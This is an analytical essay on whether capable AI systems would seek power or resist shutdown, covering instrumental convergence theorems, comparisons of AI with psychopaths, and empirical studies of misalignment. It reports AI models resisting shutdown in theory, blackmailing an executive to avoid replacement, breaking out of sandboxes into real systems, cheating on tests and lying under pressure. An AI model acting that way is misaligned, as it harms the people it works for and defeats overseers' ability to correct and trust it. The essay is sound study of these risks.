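Russell argued that designers already give machines the wrong objectives all the time, such as when social media companies maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun saw the change as an ordinary correction. He accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, and concluded that people must be able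 to update it. He expected this to be much easier with machines than with humans or companies.

Facebook could correct its system because the system didn't resist. A more capable agent might resist, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the murder pill. The coffee calculation still applies if p is the chance that somebody changes the robot's objective. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue it. They may be right that dropping a goal isn't irrational, but a robot that still wants coffee would have a reason to prevent the change beforehand.

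Russell proposed that we stop building machines that pursue a fixed, known objective. A machine that is uncertain what people want should avoid interfering with things whose value it doesn't know. If an owner who reaches for the off switch probably has a good reason, being switched off may prevent a mistake, so the uncertain robot should no longer count it as a loss of 1.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals must drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. But an orangutan has little use for power, since it can't store up fruit or pay others to pick it. In the coffee example, disabling the switch is worth exactly p to the robot, so its reason to do so can be weak, as when p is 0.01, or strong, as when the owner is reaching for the switch.

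Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could work out how to give machines the right goals, while Russell would not risk human survival even at those odds. This was a fair summary, though nobody had offered evidence for the 99.9%. LeCun's fallback argument was that no AI system was really autonomous yet and that nobody knew how to build one. That argument is much weaker now that developers build agents that plan and act in the world.

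### Counting goals

Russell's example involves one robot with one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies how often different goals lead to the same kind of behaviour. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward that depends on its state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the agent the most reward.

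They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, on average, over a range of possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay where it is, so its expected reward is 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has more power, because it can take the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

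To see why most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, including shutdown, and cares only about its long-run average reward. If we randomly shuffle four different rewards among the states, shutdown gets the highest one only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that staying on is better for at least half of the shuffles in their example, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three-quarters. The proportion can be far higher when an agent has more options. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

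These theorems don't assume that the agent values survival or power, but they do assume that its goal is a reward function over states, and they give every shuffle of the rewards among states equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers try to choose a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They prove that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, but only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

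Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli cover many kinds of non-optimal decision-making, and other researchers have considered agents that acquire some goal consistent with their training. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that results about what agents "tend" to do still describe most goals in a set, not any particular agent. A trained system may also want something other than the reward its developers used to train it.

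### Gallow's random desires

Having power can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that a billion dollars would probably help him achieve his goals, but he values his time more than the money, so he isn't trying to become a billionaire. A machine that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would be foolish to start by hoarding resources, because that would delay the milk.

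Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. How much it likes one complete way the world could turn out is independent of how much it likes any other. He proves that, in any one-off choice between two options, this agent is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one option is to gain a fortune and the other is to destroy itself, because the agent is as likely to hate a world in which it is rich as to love one.

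He does find some biases when the agent has more than two options or makes a series of choices. The agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one example, it chooses the most predictable of three options about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. It also tends to preserve its desires and to choose paths that give it more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. If the agent is highly disruptive, staying alive might even leave more to chance than dying.

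Gallow shows that we can't conclude much about an agent if we know nothing about its desires. But nobody plans to build an agent by sampling desires at random. Olds's stock trader has a goal that its owner chose, and money and continued operation would clearly help it achieve that goal. Gallow's result therefore weakens the argument that almost any superintelligence would be dangerous, but it doesn't make a particular profit-seeking agent any safer.

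### Tarsney on wider options

Tarsney defends more of the instrumental convergence thesis. He defines gaining power as becoming able to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, which choose whatever gives the best average result by their own values. He assumes we don't know which outcomes these agents value, only that they don't value all outcomes equally.

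Tarsney proves that when one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the wider option. If the wider option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

Tarsney uses this to argue that survival is usually worth having. An agent that stays alive can always do nothing, which would produce roughly the same outcome as its death, so survival gives it at least as many possibilities. Gallow would reply that the agent might care whether it survived, in which case doing nothing and dying have different outcomes. They therefore disagree partly about how finely to divide up the outcomes. Tarsney's approach fits an agent that only wants paperclips, because it values a world with a million paperclips equally whether or not it is still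 there.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the theorems may not apply to them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

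An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with any other will rule that outcome out, because this guarantees it a good result, while the other option gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else will take the other option, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting what it wants, compared with 1/3 if it rules something out. Without knowing which kind of agent it is, we can't say which option gives it more useful power.

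This problem matters less if an agent could gain nearly complete control, because almost any agent could then achieve what it wanted. But when there are many strong rivals, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things, such as a quiet life. An agent can also have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings. Each has complete power over the order, but they would lose it if they started to disagree and stopped giving way.

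### Thorstad on catastrophe

A theorem showing that agents tend to keep their options open does not show that they would disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the gap with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he works for a salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity to gain power.

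Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about how an agent will behave by shuffling its rewards. He values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. We could add blackmail and murder to the list, so that most shuffles would give a crime the highest value, without making him any more likely to commit one. He didn't get his values at random from his upbringing, and he thinks a machine won't get its values at random from training either.

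He also shows that the counting depends on how we describe the alternatives. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, we have a simple way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because Dreamland's states are so alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

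Dreamland is a good objection to arguments that count reward functions, but not to Russell's example. The coffee robot would have no reason to go to Dreamland, because there is no coffee there. Its goal gives it a reason to disable the switch, however many other possible goals would do the same.

The danger then depends largely on what training does to a system's goals. As an example of training going wrong, Thorstad mentions a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys, but started collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. He thinks systems trained on a large part of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes, and that no known case comes close to a failure that would lead to catastrophe.

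Thorstad supports this with a question based on one of Russell's scenarios, in which a machine gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model can identify what people would condemn, but psychopaths often can too. A system's behaviour when harm would help it reach its goal is better evidence of its motives than its answer to a hypothetical question.

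A system might also want some power without wanting it enough to destroy us. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this view and compare AIs to nation-states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily wipe out all its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Whether that would be enough to restrain an AI depends on how much the AI could gain by ignoring our welfare. In the coffee example, a penalty of 1 was enough to protect the off switch when the robot wanted one coffee, but not when its job was worth a thousand.

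## Where do comparisons between people and AI break down?

People compare AI with various kinds of humans, such as clever psychopaths, able people who commit few crimes, and geniuses who hold no power. Each comparison assumes that AI resembles people in a different respect, so one can fail while another holds.

### One kind of mind

Bostrom asks us to imagine the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill lying side by side. Their personalities seem vastly different, but we might be unable to tell which brain was whose. He thinks all human minds form a small cluster among possible minds, and that the differences between them look large because we judge them on a human scale.

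Humans also inherit much the same drives. They want food and company, avoid pain, and usually care about their children and their reputations. Bostrom would not be surprised to find similar wants in an intelligent alien, because it would have evolved too, but an AI need not have any of them. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, the old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists probably gave the monsters a human desire without asking whether a giant insect would have it.

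Human intelligence also covers a narrow range. If IQs follow a bell curve, about one person in 30,000 scores above 160, and in a world of 8 billion people we would expect only one to score above about 195. IQ ranks people against each other, so the scale doesn't extend to a machine far more capable than anyone. We therefore can't use a trend that researchers find between IQs of 70 and 130 to predict how such a machine would behave.

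People share practical limits too. Each of us has one body, sleeps, grows old, and depends on other people who can refuse to help. A program can run on many computers at once.

### The clever psychopath

People cite clever psychopaths to show that an AI could be intelligent without caring about anyone. This argument assumes only that if intelligence guaranteed concern for others in machines, it would do so in people too. The differences between human and machine minds do little to weaken the argument. Anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees concern would have to explain why it produces kindness in a machine with no social instincts when it fails to do so in some humans. They could still argue that intelligence guarantees concern only above a level no human reaches.

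The example of psychopaths doesn't show that an uncaring AI is likely. That conclusion would require AI systems to get their motives the way people do. But perhaps only one adult in a hundred is a psychopath, so if the human rate carried over, nearly all AI systems would care about others.

Most people aren't ruthless, but we can't rely on AI being the same. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), imagines an optimist who points out that almost none of the minds we have seen, human or machine, are ruthless. The essay replies that minds don't appear at random. Evolution gave humans social instincts, and it is not obvious how programmers could give an AI something equivalent.

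### Able people and crime

Lower crime rates among more intelligent people are a reason to expect less harm from more intelligent machines only if the causes also apply to machines, and continue to apply far above the human range of intelligence. Most of the likely causes, such as the fear of arrest or of losing a good salary, depend on human circumstances. An AI has no salary, and it may lose little if somebody switches off one copy while others are still running.

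Cooperation between clever people may not carry over to AI either. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who scored higher on intelligence tests learned to cooperate because partners retaliated when they cheated. If a partner could only keep cooperating, a player would earn 50 points a round by cheating and 48 by cooperating, so a clever, selfish player would learn to cheat. Bostrom describes a similar danger with an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might help people as long as that was the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from a world without humans, it would turn on us at once, without any change in its goal.

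Some differences between people and AI weaken the pessimists' case instead. Human greed, such as that of conquerors and tycoons, is a poor guide to what a machine would want. Bostrom says people gather much of their wealth for social reasons, such as gaining status, friends and mates. A machine need not want any of these. If it gathered resources, it would probably do so because they helped with its goal, as disabling the off switch helps Russell's coffee robot. Deterrence could also work on an AI, provided that people could catch it and it had something to lose.

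### The genius without power

LeCun's example of Einstein works better as an argument about motives than about ability, and the difference between human and machine drives strengthens it. Humans evolved in groups where rank mattered, yet some of the most intelligent people showed little interest in ruling anyone. If intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate even in our species, there is less reason to expect that wish in a machine that never competed for mates.

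The example is much weaker as evidence that a brilliant AI couldn't gain power, because that conclusion assumes the AI would have the limits of a single brilliant person. Suppose a system works as well as a good scientist but ten times as fast, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. In one year the copies would do 100,000 years of work, which is what 2,000 scientists would do in fifty-year careers.

Bostrom adds that software agents might swap memories and download skills, so copies could quickly share what one of them had learned. Einstein couldn't pass on his understanding of physics to an assistant that quickly. Bostrom also thinks such agents might care little about the survival of any particular copy, since another with the same goal could carry on.

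The essay on ruthless ASI points out that humans invented language, science and a world economy worth about $100 trillion with the same brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa. They did so collectively and over many generations, so a large population of AI copies might be more like a civilisation than a genius. Einstein's lack of power is therefore little evidence of what such a population could do.

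Copying has limits, however. The copies would need electricity, chips and somewhere to run, and 10,000 of them wouldn't automatically have any more legal authority than one. They also might not cooperate. If they all wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist, they would share an aim, which a dictator and his officials often don't. But if each wanted to maximise its own reward, they could be rivals. People could also run thousands of copies of a different system to monitor them.

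### Is an AI like a psychopath?

Many people go further and say that an AI would be a psychopath, or already is one. Nerantzi's *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (2025) collects newspaper headlines that make this claim, including one about "Norman, the world's first psychopath AI". The neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry warns in Fortune (*Neuroscientist who studies how the brain learns information explains why...*) that a system without emotion, empathy or a moral compass would be "the perfect psychopath". He says that if somebody gave it the power to solve climate change, it might start by drastically reducing the human population.

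Nerantzi finds two similarities between psychopaths and AI agents. Both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both can still work out how to get what they want. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and his imagination. Similarly, a customer-service chatbot can recognise that someone is angry and write a soothing reply without having felt anger.

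However, she compares AI with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but, unlike typical psychopaths, not reckless. They resemble the patient embezzler who would score too low on Hare's checklist to count as a psychopath. Most research on psychopathic offenders is about more impulsive people, so it has little bearing on this comparison.

Nerantzi also notes that psychopaths are conscious and can suffer, while there is not enough evidence that any AI can. She says AI agents choose actions but don't choose or reassess the goals that people give them. Yet she describes both psychopaths and AI as rational calculators of their own interest, which doesn't fit AI very well. A psychopath lacks some human feelings but still has human appetites, such as for money, sex and excitement. Russell's robot has no such appetites, and it fetches the coffee for someone else.

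*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that an AI would simulate empathy without feeling it, as a psychopath does, and that nobody can sustain an ethical system without real empathy. Even if this is right, a lack of empathy doesn't make a psychopath dangerous unless he also wants something he can get by hurting people. Unlike a psychopath, who goes on wanting things all his life, an AI might want nothing once it had finished its task.

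In other ways, an AI could be worse. A con man gets bored, makes careless mistakes and fears prison, and once he has enough money he may leave his victims alone. A system with an open-ended goal might have none of these limits, and calling it a psychopath would understate the danger.

A lack of emotion may also affect machines and humans differently. Nerantzi describes Elliott, a former businessman and patient of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. A brain tumour and the surgery to remove it left Elliott emotionally numb. He then struggled with trivial decisions, such as choosing a doctor's appointment, and took irrational risks. Damasio suspected that Elliott's reasoning had become too cold-blooded to give different options different values. A Go program, however, can compare moves by their chances of winning without having feelings about them.

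### Characters from human writing

These differences suggest that we can learn little about AI from human motives. But the language models behind today's chatbots learned from human writing, and they may have picked up human motives from it.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how this could happen. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how books, articles and online conversations continue. To predict what a jealous colleague in a story will do, it has to represent what such a person wants. The model therefore learns to simulate a huge range of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to.

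This would explain some strange results. When researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, so the training may have led the model to play a malicious character. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a request for insecure code, since a person who writes it on request needn't be malicious. Models also sometimes talk as if they were human. One model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

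If Marks and colleagues are right, comparisons with people become much more useful. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar human traits, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. An AI that never underwent natural selection could still act as if it wanted to dominate, because it learned to imitate people who wanted to. This would weaken Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution. Models can also learn from stories about machines. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it completed it with "making paperclips". But models can pick up kindness from human writing in the same way.

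In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) retrained seven language models on the answers that an extremely Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person would give to personality questionnaires. The smallest training set had only 36 questions. The retrained models scored higher for dark traits on a different questionnaire and approved of harm more often in moral dilemmas. When the harm was wrong by both utilitarian and rule-based standards, models trained on all three traits approved of it 44% of the time, compared with 22% for the original models. Such small training sets probably couldn't have taught these traits from scratch, which suggests that the models had already learned them.

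The original models scored lower for psychopathy than for the other two traits. This is some evidence against the view that all AIs are psychopaths, but it may only show that developers had trained the models to sound considerate.

Traits that go together in people may also occur separately in a machine. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) found patterns of activity in one language model that differed when it answered as a manipulative character rather than a kind one. They then strengthened the patterns linked to manipulation. On a five-point scale, the model's callousness rose from 1.8 to 3.7, while its score for understanding emotions fell only from 3.9 to 3.5. Berg and Lulla see the same combination in people with dark traits. The model also became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage, but no more willing to hide a car's defect from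 a buyer or let a colleague take the blame.

Most human manipulators are less scrupulous about lying than the model Berg and Lulla tested. But Berg and Lulla tested only one model, with a few questions about deception, and the retrained models in the study by Lulla and colleagues did tell more lies. Whether a callous AI is also dishonest may depend on how it was made callous.

Questionnaires are a poor way to find out whether a model has feelings. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that language models did well on tests of understanding emotions but scored far below humans on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions. Yet the unmodified model in Berg and Lulla's study gave itself the highest possible score for caring about others. In both cases, the answers may reflect how the models had learned to describe themselves.

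It is also unclear how much of an AI's behaviour its character explains. Some people picture a language model as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster with alien aims that wears the friendly assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues think the experiments so far do little to settle whether this is right, but they count one observation against strong versions of it. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, as an ordinary text predictor might, and showed no sign of a hidden aim.

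In another test, which is harder to explain, the researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it usually avoids, which involves poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the user's message, it gave an 88% chance to the side of the coin that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Before its later training, the model usually gave the two sides about equal chances. The assistant's preferences therefore seem to affect the text even when another character is speaking.

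Marks and colleagues accept that a system can learn to pursue goals without imitating anyone. For example, programs have become superhuman at Go without seeing any human games. As developers train language models more by rewarding results, the models' human-like character might matter less, although Marks and colleagues did not notice this happening in 2025.

The essay on ruthless ASI says that an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating skilled people or by searching for the actions that best achieve an aim. Imitation doesn't make an AI ruthless by default, because most people aren't ruthless. But an AI that relies on search may turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", or drug people to make them happy. The essay argues that superintelligence will require the full power of such a search, and is therefore likely to be ruthless. A reader replied that a language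 model could learn human-like goals first and keep them as it became better at pursuing them. If so, even a superintelligence might want similar things to us. Otherwise, comparisons with people will become less useful as AI systems rely less on imitation.

### What people infer from an AI's intelligence

People often judge AI as they would judge a person, without considering these differences. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total to see whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

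Four pilot studies were only about AI. The other five compared a fictional AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In some, participants read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as either extremely high or very low in intelligence. In others, Tom or OmegaAI began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough, which in Tom's case was a pill.

In all nine studies, people expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. They might have meant only that a clever agent would understand moral rules better. Three of the studies therefore defined intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goal the agent had, and asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. The competence questions included how well the agent could predict whether its actions would have good or bad outcomes, and the motivation questions included how concerned it was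 to avoid harm.

In one of these studies, the rise to superhuman intelligence increased expected moral competence by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale for both Tom and OmegaAI. Expected moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. Myers and Everett find the larger rise for OmegaAI remarkable because humans depend on cooperation, so we have more reason to expect intelligence and morality to go together in people than in machines. But when another study asked people directly how much the breakthrough would change the agent's morality, they expected similar changes in both.

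People may be partly right to expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. A machine can't be concerned about harm if it isn't intelligent enough to know what harm is, so making it more intelligent at least makes concern possible. But this can't be the full explanation, because people also expected greater morality in two pilot studies where the AI started out comparable to current models, although those studies did not separate motivation from competence.

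Greater intelligence increased an AI's perceived danger in some studies, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest. In the study that asked directly about the breakthrough's effects, people expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, since a more capable system could do more damage even if it were less likely to be malicious.

In the study that found the larger rise in OmegaAI's expected motivation, the breakthrough also raised people's trust in OmegaAI by about two points but hardly changed their trust in Tom. Myers and Everett suggest that people find it easier to imagine a deliberately cruel human than a deliberately cruel machine. If so, people may overlook the danger from an AI that harms them out of indifference.

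The participants were mostly British and were judging short descriptions, so they might respond differently to an AI they had used. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to match human moral judgements better, but they attribute this largely to safety training. They worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need for developers to keep paying for that training.

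## Do more capable AI systems behave better or worse?

Larger language models answer moral dilemmas more like people do, which gives some support to the common belief that more intelligent machines are more moral. But how a model acts is better evidence of its motives than how it answers questions, so researchers have also given models tasks during which they could harm someone.

### Choosing whom a car should hit

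In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people around the world made 40 million decisions about what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. For instance, the car might have to hit either an old man or a young one. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on up to 10,000 such dilemmas each.

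Takemoto calculated how much each of nine factors changed a model's chance of sparing somebody. The factors included the characters' ages, how many there were and whether they were crossing the road legally. The "distance" between a model and people combines the differences on all nine. A perfect match has a distance of 0, and a model that differed from people by 0.3 on every factor would have a distance of 0.9 (the square root of 9 × 0.3²).

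Larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the values a model learns in training), were closer to people. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with a distance about 21% shorter, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) had found the same pattern in a smaller set of open models. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with 1 to 3 billion.

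Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, but reasoning mattered mainly for small models. According to Takemoto's fitted formula, it reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and by only about 9% for one with 100 billion.

These studies measure moral competence much more than moral motivation. The model has nothing to gain by hitting the old man, so it gives up nothing by choosing as people would. Psychopathic offenders also give fairly ordinary answers to dilemmas. The studies also judge models against what people prefer, which isn't always what is right. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to spare people of high social status, so a model that ignored status would score as less human-like.

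It is also unclear why larger models do better. They may have learned more about human preferences from human writing. Myers and Everett instead credit safety training and say that capable models without it do not show the same alignment, but they don't test this. Takemoto can't test it either, having mostly used models already trained to follow instructions, because other models often give unusable answers. After allowing for size, Takemoto found that newer models were no closer to people than older ones, which is some evidence that better training methods don't explain the trend. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so training methods had little time to change.

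### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can also study this question within a single model, by trying to change its conduct while leaving its ability alone. Betley and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

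The researchers then asked the retrained model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, so most of the retrained model's answers were still acceptable. The model did not turn hostile when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

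Other kinds of bad advice have similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that gave no misaligned answers until the researchers trained it on risky financial data. Afterwards, 40.7% of its answers were misaligned, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction linked to honesty. Its honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, well above its score before the bad training. But at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. A model can therefore become more honest than it originally was and still have worse aims, or at least talk as if it does.

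Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that bad training worsens a model's answers to a broad range of questions, but some much more than others. The model's internal activity before this training partly predicted which questions would get the worst answers. This fits the suggestion that such training brings out characters the model had already learned from human writing.

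In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a popular account of this research, Crable writes that models can take on sociopathic traits "for no clear reason at all". That is misleading, because somebody has to train the model on bad examples first, even if nobody intended the wider effect. Crable also reports that the psychologist Roshni Lulla could get models to behave like sociopaths with a little prompting, while strongly kind prompts only made them neutral. Prompting is an especially clean comparison because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

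Retraining could reduce a model's ability as well as change its conduct. Betley and colleagues counted only coherent answers, so the model was still making sense when it gave the hostile ones, although coherence is only a rough sign of ability. The 6,000 examples were also a tiny addition to the text from which a model like GPT-4o gets its knowledge and skills, so the model's conduct probably changed far more than its ability did.

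If so, a model's good conduct isn't a by-product of its intelligence, since a small amount of training can remove much of it and leave most of the intelligence in place. The two models have similar ability but behave differently, which is a small-scale example of the orthogonality thesis. Ability could still affect conduct, and more capable models might even generalise more readily from a few bad examples. The smaller open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time after the same training on insecure code, but it came from a different developer, so size may not be the reason.

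### Blackmail in a fictional company

A model can say that AI should enslave humans without harming anyone. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports experiments on what models would do to reach an ordinary goal. In the best-known one, a model managed the email of a fictional company and had instructions to promote the company's business aims. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair.

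Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone or trained them to be hostile for the experiment. As in Russell's example of the coffee robot, the threat helped them stay in operation and finish the job.

Ability made little difference in the one comparison within a model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger and generally more capable than Flash, blackmailed the executive in 95% of trials. But with blackmail in nearly every trial, there was little room for a difference to show.

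Critics objected that the scenario was artificial. The model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and evidence of the affair appeared in its inbox just when it was useful. Readers of fiction expect a secret like that to be used, and a language model that learned from fiction may have continued the story as they would expect. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged these problems and said they knew of no such blackmail in real use.

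The 96% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices. It is stronger evidence that safety training had not given the models a firm rule against blackmail, because a model with such a rule would have refused even in a contrived scenario.

One result counts against the idea that the models were only playing along. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials in which it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded the situation was a test. If the model had only been playing along, it would have blackmailed the executive more often when it thought it was in a test.

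### Tests that reached the real world

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

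These events partly answer the complaint about artificial scenarios, because the people affected were real. But they are harder to interpret as evidence of motives, because a model in a hacking exercise has instructions to break into something and may wrongly believe that everything it can reach belongs to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a mistake in the set-up, the models were online, and they broke into real systems. They may have been careless, but given what they had been told, the break-ins don't show that they intended real harm.

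Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and found no others as serious. In most of those records the model probably had no chance to do anything similar, so dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate.

A model can also overstep simply because it keeps trying. UK AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because the institute had set it up wrongly. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing system. It did no damage. A less capable but equally persistent model might never have got that far.

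### Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2

An AI agent usually works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can use. More capable models are better at finding ways out, so a model that escapes more often doesn't necessarily have worse motives. Suppose a weak model can find a way out of 10% of sandboxes and takes half of those opportunities, while a strong model can find a way out of 80% and takes a tenth of them. The strong model escapes more often (8% of the time, compared with 5%) even though it is much less inclined to escape when it can.

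*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that reduces this problem. The test gives Anthropic's models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the task. Because the way out is easier to find, the results depend less on skill and more on what a model does with the opportunity. Recent Claude models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, but they went on to do something misaligned far less often than earlier models.

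In test results that Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released five months earlier. The newer model was also more capable. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in finding security flaws.

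This is a clear case of a more capable model behaving better, but other comparisons between Claude models look different:

- Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known security flaws and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, yet their rates in the sandbox tests were almost the same (3.1% and 3.3%).
- Mythos 5 was more capable than the earlier Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found a similar, low level of misaligned behaviour in both.
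- Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, according to Anthropic, and more often asserted things it knew to be false when its instructions asked it to.

These mixed results fit better with the view that conduct depends on what developers try to correct, and how well they succeed, than with the view that ability controls it. Anthropic had good reason to work on Mythos 5's behaviour in sandboxes after the incident at the UK institute, although it isn't clear from the figures alone which changes in training made the difference. Instructions also matter. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made it reach outside up to 96% less often.

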